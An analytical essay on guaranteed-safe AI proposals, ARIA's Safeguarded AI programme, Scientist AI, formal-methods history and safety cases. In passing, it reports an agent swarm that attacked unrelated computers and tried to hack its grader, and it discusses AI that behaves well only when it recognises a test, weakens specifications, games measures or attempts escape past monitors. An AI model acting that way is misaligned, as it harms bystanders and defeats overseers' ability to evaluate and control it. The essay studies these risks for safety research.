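Andrew Dickson made a detailed case against both papers in 2024, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers much of it. Dickson's central objection is that a proof covers a formal model, and that any model of the physical world will be "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain". He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers proved that its software was free of certain design errors, but nobody proved that the craft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software from running.

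Ammann replies that a model can be incomplete and still support a valid guarantee. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Likewise, the grid model doesn't predict when anyone will boil a kettle, but its conclusion holds for every pattern of demand in the range. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning it includes everything the real system might do, and possibly more.

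This is a good answer to the complaint that models are imprecise. It doesn't show that people can find a range wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful, and the prospects seem to differ a lot between subjects. Grid engineers have measured demand for decades, and the habits of a million customers largely average out. Biology is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesizer that makes a sequence only if the risk of a harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson thinks predicting the harm would require simulating a whole human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback on their paper, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

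Ammann thinks a simpler test would be enough to show that a virus cannot infect people. The test would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which are designed to enter cells, so Ammann suggests stockpiling antibodies against the risky proteins and refusing only those that no antibody can stop. Ammann admits that this is beyond current abilities. The test also covers only viruses that infect people, so it would not stop somebody from making a toxin or a virus that attacks wheat.

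People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and checking the specification against all of them. In reply to Ammann, a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. An easy one assumes that a person who reads a message might do anything physically possible, but the gatekeeper would then have to block every message, because some reader might respond to it with violence. To let any message through, someone has to rule out some reactions, and no theory of psychology is good enough to justify that for every reader.

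Tegmark and Omohundro had written that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled", but Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for anything that depends on what particular individuals do. Ammann recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. There is still no way to specify harmless conversation, and Ammann doesn't claim otherwise.

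Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good enough models must be possible. The most worrying AI systems would be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate picture of the world. If AI can have such a picture, people should be able to build world models of similar quality. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, and can choose one whose results are easy to predict, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might accept.

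Dickson raised two more practical objections. First, guarantees may hold only for short periods. The backup controller solves this for the grid, because checking one second ahead is enough when something safe can always take over. It doesn't solve it for irreversible actions, such as publishing the recipe for a weapon. Second, a buyer cannot tell whether the machine they are buying is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and hardware that shows when it has been tampered with, which would help, though the buyer would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

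Ammann also limits how capable an AI the approach is meant to handle. It is for systems that are too dangerous to deal with directly, perhaps because they could manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers, but that cannot discover new laws of physics by thought alone. An AI that could do that might find a way to affect the grid that no engineer's model includes. Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, had promised control "no matter how superintelligent an AI is".

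### ARIA's £59 million programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which the British research agency ARIA launched in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. It originally had three technical areas:

- Scaffolding: languages and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.
- Machine learning: AI that would help experts write the models, propose actions and find the proofs.
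- Applications: gatekeepers for real systems, such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

ARIA wanted to show that AI could be both useful and provably safe in such systems, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects in the first area, many of them in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics suited to combining different kinds of models. Together they were to produce a "dissertation-length" definition of the languages. Under the 2025 timetable, the theorists had until September 2026 to finish it, and programmers then had about a year to turn it into software.

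The machine-learning area addressed the objection that provably safe AI would not be competitive. In April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited teams to bid for a single £18 million award and offered up to five of them a share of £1 million to prepare their bids. The winner would adapt a frontier model to help write world models, reason about them, verify that plans were safe, and train controllers with backups.

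ARIA thought the result could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it was strict about who could hold it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the full call published in June, required a British non-profit with excellent computer security and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million pledged from other sources. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a separate non-profit. Bids closed on 1 October, and ARIA planned to tell applicants its decision on 17 November.

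On 28 November ARIA announced that there would be no award. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought frontier companies would soon produce most of the necessary abilities anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less, and he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping the process immediately.

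Dalrymple's forecast about proofs held up well. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries. The evidence is weaker for world models, because those proofs concern programs, whose behaviour follows from their code, whereas a model of a power grid depends on measurements of how the grid behaves. The decision also had a drawback that better models cannot make up for. ARIA had wanted a public-interest organization to control these abilities, and the companies that now supply them don't meet its conditions.

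### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA next dropped its planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks. It explained on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that these projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general chat service. The idea depended on the possibility that companies would not make risky AI openly available, but frontier companies had since shown that they would. A gatekeeper might have been attractive as the only way to use a powerful model on a power grid, but by 2026 anyone could buy access to such a model.

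In May 2026 Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, which says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. The £18 million went to the first area, now called tooling, to build software that lets large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. Applications would start with cybersecurity.

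The original plan was to control what powerful AI could do, while the new one is to protect the things it might attack, on the assumption that powerful AI will be widely available. That seems sensible, since a verified program resists an attacker whether or not the attacker's AI has a gatekeeper. But it gives up the part of the proposal that was new. Researchers had been verifying software for decades, and ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had led one such effort, the HACMS programme.

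ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, describes cybersecurity work that will run in eight-week cycles. Teams will spend six weeks building a piece of software and proving its security properties with the help of AI. An independent team that has watched the development from the start will then attack the software for a week, and everyone will spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. The short cycles address a weakness of the Orange Book evaluations, which took so long that products were out of date when they passed. The attacks test the assumptions as well as the proof, because the attackers can use anything the specification left out.

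ARIA acknowledges that the specification may be incomplete and that the proofs don't cover deceptive emails, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks. It estimates that attacks purely on the behaviour of software and hardware account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs for every program would leave more than half of the damage.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If the first teams started on 1 September as planned, their first cycle ended in late October. ARIA still described the benefits as what success "could bring". It also kept the call open for more teams, with decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

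Some work on physical systems continues from the first round. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of those chains. The team is now working with companies to build and test AI tools based on the models. This is useful groundwork, but it is still some way from an opaque frontier model running a supply chain behind a gatekeeper.

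### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and another co-author of the 2024 paper, has proposed restricting what kind of system people build, rather than requiring that it be easy to analyze. His "Scientist AI" would explain and predict but have no goals of its own, and it could be a large neural network that nobody can read. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop it.

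Dalrymple and colleagues describe how the approach would produce a world model. The system considers many theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability based on that data. Calculating these probabilities exactly would take far too long, so developers train a network to generate theories roughly in proportion to their probabilities. They can also favour theories that translate well into ordinary language, so that people can inspect them.

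The reason for keeping many theories is caution. Suppose somebody asks whether a planned action will cause serious harm. Theories with 95% of the probability put the risk at 0.1%, while the remaining theories put it at 40%. A system that used only its favourite theory would report 0.1%. The average over all the theories is

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.4 \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2%. If the limit is 1%, a gatekeeper that uses the average blocks the action and one that uses the favourite theory allows it.

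The guarantee here is that the network's probabilities should approach the correct ones as its size or training time increases. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as a kind of guarantee, but say a strong one needs a known limit on the error after a finite amount of computation. Without that limit, someone who has to make a decision can't tell whether the 2% is accurate. The probabilities can also mislead if the true theory is not among those the system can consider, a problem that Taylor's cat-recognizing system had in a simpler form.

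A system without goals would avoid some of the dangers of an AI that pursues them, but its users would still have goals. Somebody could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to make money and have another program carry out each answer, and the two together would behave much like an agent. Scientist AI would therefore need restrictions on its use as well as its design, unless its job is to check other companies' agents, in which case those companies would have to agree to the checks.

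LawZero's Scientist AI is among the first 60 projects to win public grants from Britain's Alignment Project (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). The grants average £450,000, which would pay for research but not for training a rival to a frontier model.

### Who would have to adopt these designs?

Most of the guarantees people have proved are for software or fairly simple controllers. Engineers have proved, for example, that certain robots avoid collisions and certain aircraft controllers stay within safe limits, in both cases according to a model. Nobody has proved comparable results for a frontier AI acting in an open environment, and most of what Tegmark and Omohundro wanted, such as an AGI that provably never lies, is still a hope.

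The proposals depend on frontier developers to very different degrees. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs nearly everyone to cooperate. If one country makes powerful chips that run any program, an AI can run on them without the proofs that other chips require. A gatekeeper for a power grid needs much less cooperation. The electricity company can buy a model, isolate it and check its proposals without asking the developer to change anything, and its customers are safer even if nobody else does the same. But the gatekeeper protects them only from mistakes by the company's own AI. Reducing the risk from frontier models in general would require their developers to put them behind gatekeepers and stop offering them for open-ended conversation, which many customers pay for. Similarly, Hatfield-Dodds likes verified tools but considers them uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI.

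ARIA's cybersecurity work needs developers' models but doesn't need the developers to adopt a design. It also needs the people who maintain important software to install the verified versions, so ARIA judges applicants partly on whether they can get their work into use. Ammann lists as an open question how far the programme can rely on frontier models staying steerable until 2030. A proof checker will reject a false proof from an untrustworthy model, but it can't detect that the model has subtly weakened the specification. The programme therefore depends to some extent on the prosaic alignment of the models it uses.

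Dalrymple hopes frontier companies will want the tools for their own reasons. They need difficult tasks to train their models on, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. ARIA will give the tools away, and Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "win-win". Companies could well adopt the tools, because doing so would improve their products. A safety programme would then be helping to train more capable models, which is what Ngo criticizes the prosaic researchers for doing.

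## How far do the past cases apply to AI?

Safety researchers have repeatedly restricted themselves to designs they could analyze, while more capable systems came from elsewhere. This history is some evidence that they should drop the restriction, but the known cases may be unrepresentative, and the analyzable designs may have fallen behind for reasons that had little to do with analyzability. AI also differs from earlier software in ways that could weaken or reverse the lesson.

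### Which projects people remember

Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, have long had a poor reputation. According to *Formal Methods*, lecture slides from a 1997 security conference, software safety techniques took at least ten times too long, and there was "no ray of hope". *Formal methods*, slides from a 2001 university course, says interest fell steeply in the late 1970s and 1980s because correctness proofs had not delivered what was promised, but later revived.

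Meanwhile, programmers were using a formal method every day without calling it one. *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream* (Rushby, 2007) counts a compiler's type check as a simple formal analysis. The check must be fast and give no false alarms, so it finds only a limited range of errors. *Disappearing Formal Methods*, also by Rushby, recommended hiding stronger checks inside familiar tools in the same way. Formal methods that succeed like this become ordinary engineering and lose the name, which failed methods keep.

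Suppose 20 projects restrict themselves to analyzable designs. Twelve fail and eight succeed, but six of the eight become part of ordinary tools and lose their old name. Someone who counts only the projects that still go by that name will find two successes among 14, or 14%, when the true success rate is 40%.

Selection can also make these methods look better than they are. *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (Amey, 2004) reports that formality has mostly been beneficial where industry has adopted it, but companies presumably adopt it where they expect it to work. Similarly, people talk about the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. Most experiments produce nothing useful either, so a long list of abandoned theories is not in itself a reason to prefer experiments.

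The cases in this history all involve a conflict between analysis and capability, so they can't show how often such conflicts arise, though they are better evidence of how one happens.

### What made the analyzable designs lose

The work that analysis required explains much of why formal methods were slow to reach ordinary software. Rushby writes that early formal methods relied on proofs by hand because computers could not yet do the calculations effectively. Faster processors, better algorithms and more modest aims later reduced that work, and adoption followed, although the programs themselves had not become more analyzable. Companies began selling tools that looked for particular kinds of error in ordinary C programs, without trying to prove that a whole program was correct.

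The older methods also took longer to become useful. A full proof has few benefits until someone finishes it, so a company that runs out of time halfway through may get little for its money. A tool that looks for errors, by contrast, is useful as soon as it finds one.

Timing and demand also mattered. Customers' move to workstations would have hurt sales of Digital's security kernel even without the formal work, although the careful development was partly why the kernel came so late. Honeywell estimated that a proof would add little to sales, which suggests that most customers would not have paid for one even if it had arrived promptly.

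Neural networks are a harder case for defenders of restriction. In the 1980s, computer vision researchers treated their subject as applied mathematics, using geometry, optimization and probability models. They had largely completed the geometric analysis by the 1990s, but computers became good at recognizing objects only later, when they learned from large collections of pictures. Easier proofs would not have helped much, because a proof would have needed a stated rule for recognizing a cat, and nobody could write one down.

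Nguyen points out that a network's equations are the network itself, whereas a physicist's equations may fail to match the physical world. The obstacle in AI is that people can't understand the network's equations. Restricting designs to what people can understand therefore seems to have reduced capability more in AI than in chips or compilers. The size of the difference is hard to judge because developers have spent far more on opaque networks, whose dense calculations also suit the chips that run them. Those chips account for some of the extra cost of OpenAI's sparse networks.

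### Where AI differs from earlier software

Hoare attributed software's reliability partly to people removing errors from products already in use. This works only if they can recover from the failures that reveal the errors. Suppose developers need to learn from 50 failures, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being too severe to recover from. They have about a 95% chance of recovering from all 50, but only about an 8% chance if one in 20 failures is expected to be unrecoverable.

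*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a recent failure in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Correction by experience depends on warnings like this incident, but the next failure may not be small enough to learn from.

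Tests may also be less informative for AI. Engineers can test an aircraft wing under a few loads and trust the results for loads in between, because a wing responds smoothly. Rushby notes that software doesn't respond smoothly, since one different choice can send a program down an entirely different path. A capable AI may also recognize a test and behave well only during it. Choosing tests at random, as Hoare's companies did, would not prevent this, because the AI could still recognize a test it hadn't predicted.

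If the danger is an AI that conceals what it will do, the history of secure operating systems is a better guide than the history of telephone exchanges, because Trojan horses, unlike ordinary programming errors, are designed to escape testing. The designers of security kernels restricted themselves to designs they could analyze because testing and patching had failed against deliberate attackers. That part of the record supports restriction, although few customers bought the resulting systems.

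AI has reduced the effort needed to write proofs, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries showed. If that effort was the main obstacle, analyzable designs should now do better. However, making proofs easier to write doesn't supply specifications for harmlessness or honesty, and the AI that writes proofs can also help build more capable AI. David Manheim, whose defence of mathematical theory is discussed below, doubts that AI will help safety mathematics more than it helps capabilities work.

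Governments can require assurance, but the Orange Book shows how little a purchasing rule achieves when officials waive it and most customers can buy something else. Compulsion may even have hurt formal methods. Rushby thinks that early requirements led engineers to believe nobody would use these methods unless "a professor or regulator" insisted. A law that covered every frontier developer would be much harder to avoid than a purchasing rule, so the Orange Book is only weak evidence against such a law. Its evaluators would still need to finish examining a model before it was out of date, and the Orange Book's evaluators often failed to finish in time.

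### An illustration of what a restricted project is worth

A restricted project can pay off in two ways. Frontier systems may turn out to fit its assumptions, or some of its ideas, tools or people may be useful even though they don't. If p is the chance that frontier systems fit, A is the project's value in that case and C is the value of what carries over otherwise, the expected value is

$$V = pA + (1-p)C.$$

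The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. A stays at 100 while the other two vary. A negative C means the project does harm, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

| Chance that frontier systems fit | C = −10 | C = 0 | C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.5 | 5 | 24 |
| 25% | 17.5 | 25 | 40 |
| 50% | 45 | 50 | 60 |

Suppose the alternative is an empirical project that is certain to be worth 20. In 2017, Dewey estimated a 25% chance that MIRI's theory would apply to advanced AI at all. At that probability, the restricted project is better even if nothing carries over. At 5%, it is better only if C is more than about 16. In the top right-hand cell, 19 of the 24 points come from carry-over.

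A researcher who thinks frontier systems probably won't fit the analyzable designs should care a lot about how much of the work other people could reuse. For example, LOCK's type enforcement went into a commercial firewall, whereas MIRI's private work on an alternative to gradient descent left outsiders little to reuse.

A should include only what the project adds to other people's work. If others would have solved most of the problem anyway, A might be 40 instead of 100, which would lower the middle cell from 25 to 10. Many disagreements about research priorities are disagreements about these quantities.

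### Work on the systems people are building

In 2022 some researchers argued for what they called pragmatic AI safety. They thought p and C were both low for most abstract theory. In their view, machine learning advances when somebody turns a problem into a measurement, because researchers can then compare methods and notice small improvements. A field can't choose the kind of solution it gets, and vision researchers who wanted a mathematical one eventually had to give up on it.

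They also observed that a new technique can make years of research irrelevant. For example, little of the language processing work from before 2018 still matters. Somebody worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a method still in use in 2022, but that person could have built a lasting dataset or trained students who later became professors. As an argument about C, this means that people and data carry over better than techniques do.

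The argument also counts against techniques designed for today's networks, because another change could make those techniques obsolete. Its advocates accepted this, but thought that deep learning had a reasonable chance of lasting and that, even if it didn't, empirical work would leave useful datasets and a larger community.

Measurement is a more serious difficulty. The pragmatists distrusted measures that rely heavily on human judgement, because people are slow, expensive and inconsistent. Yet harm and honesty are hard to measure without people, and a model trained to score well may learn to exploit the measure. A benchmark could then show steady progress on the wrong thing. The pragmatists' position is strongest when people can reproduce and recognize failures, and weakest when an AI conceals them.

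Working on current systems can also make C negative, and Ngo argues that this happened with language models. The pragmatists themselves warned against spending years advancing capabilities in the hope that this would later help safety, because the field is too unpredictable for such plans.

### Keep funding mathematical theory

Yudkowsky came to think that advanced AI would arrive too soon for MIRI's kind of theory to have much effect. Manheim called this conclusion "at best premature". He argued that many machine learning safety projects investigate problems that theorists had identified years earlier. Informed oversight, for example, is a problem that MIRI listed in 2016 and developers still struggle with. A clear statement of a problem can therefore be useful for later systems even when no theorem applies to them.

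Manheim also thinks the arrival date of advanced AI is too uncertain to justify abandoning slow research. If advanced AI arrives soon, every technical approach is less likely to succeed and people will depend more on policy, but if it takes longer, theory will have time to help. Theory might also be needed if methods that work on AI of roughly human ability fail on far more capable systems.

His most practical argument was that mathematicians who could contribute to theory would not necessarily be good at experiments with large networks, and he did not think that safety work on language models was seriously short of funds. If he was right, moving a mathematician out of theory gains less than it seems to. Theory also costs little, because it doesn't require much computing power.

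Critics reply that a theory of agents should explain something about the partly agent-like systems that already exist. Experiments on those systems are easy to run, and a theorist who can't think of a relevant one has no obvious way to find out if the theory is wrong. Manheim's examples of influence don't fully answer this, because a theory can raise good questions and still give wrong answers. He thinks theory is among the kinds of safety work least likely to speed up AI, but one reader reported keeping several ideas private for over a year because the ideas seemed too relevant to capabilities.

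### Aim theory at trained networks

One compromise is to keep the mathematics but apply it to more realistic systems. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, asks for guarantees about agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware, rather than about idealized predictors that nobody could build. This raises p in the formula because the theory starts from systems like those in use.

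One problem on the agenda is how training generalizes. Infinitely many functions fit the same training examples but differ on other inputs. A model that has learned to help people and one that has learned to get high scores could give identical answers throughout training, then behave differently when no one is scoring them. Which one developers get may depend on the network's design, the training method and the data. UK AISI wants a theory of how these choices affect the result.

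It also aims to predict what will happen during a training run. A network has billions of weights, but a few summary quantities might describe its development, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without reference to each molecule. If one of these quantities signalled that deceptive behaviour was about to emerge, developers could change the training before it did. Tests of the finished model would come later and might miss the deception.

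The agenda describes gaps in existing guarantees. Some proofs about debate between AI systems describe an equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy, so the result holds only if training gets close enough to that state. Others show that a property such as honesty will hold in all but a fraction ε of cases. If ε is 0.1%, a system that answers a million questions could be dishonest on 1,000 of them, possibly the most important ones.

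Progress so far gives limited grounds for optimism. Nguyen notes that few theories of deep learning make reliable predictions far from the conditions they were developed under, whereas gravity explains both falling objects on Earth and the Moon's orbit. Researchers can predict how a model's error will fall as they add computing power, but UK AISI says they cannot yet explain the mechanism. This programme's advantage over a general theory of agents is that researchers can test a prediction on a real network and discard a bad theory quickly.

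### Slow capabilities until assurance catches up

Amodei now wants to slow the pace of AI, which the other positions take as given. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the problems that mattered. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

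*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and limits on the overall pace of progress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block both releases and internal training that posed an unacceptable risk. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models.

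Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It also delayed the next model's initial training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that its makers can't stop, six waits would total only 84 days. Six waits at the proposed legal minimum would total 360 to 540 days, which is near the lower end of what Amodei says would help. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies could keep doing research with older models while they waited.

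Häggström thinks a company on course for catastrophe should stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would combine slower progress with tighter controls on chip sales to China. MIRI, which has put policy ahead of research since 2024, wants an international agreement to halt.

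People also disagree about who should set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not enough, since a single company that didn't go along could put everyone at risk. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the law instead, arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but companies that make many small custom models can't.

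Still, support within the industry is considerable. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on a letter from employees of the leading companies. OpenAI's leaders have called for shared limits that would require laboratories to demonstrate their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. But the United States had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

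Analyzable designs lost partly because they arrived late, and slowing down would address that. The Blacker security devices took five years to evaluate, so a 90-day delay would have made little difference to them. AI can now write some proofs within days or weeks, and for those a 90-day delay could matter. But working out what to prove may take much longer, and a delay helps only if researchers spend the time on that.

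### Safety cases

Developers can combine proofs, tests and operating procedures in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes a rigorous argument difficult.

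OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse when it releases them. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

In a safety case for a training run, a company might claim that the model can't cause damage outside the company. It could support that claim with a proof that the isolating software has no unintended exits, tests showing that the monitor detects escape attempts, and drills showing that staff can stop the run in time. If each layer fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. But suppose that once in 1,000 attempts a single problem, such as a stolen administrator's password,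 defeats all three. The combined failure rate is then about one in 1,000, however good the separate layers are.

A safety case can also turn into paperwork. Rushby contrasts evidence about a product with evidence about the process that produced it, and summarizes the usual approach to software as "we'll show how hard we tried". This reliance on process evidence was a weakness of the lower Orange Book classes and their successors. A list of completed reviews would give regulators little evidence about whether a model could escape. Proofs are useful because they are evidence about the product. A proof about the isolating software, for example, holds even if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.
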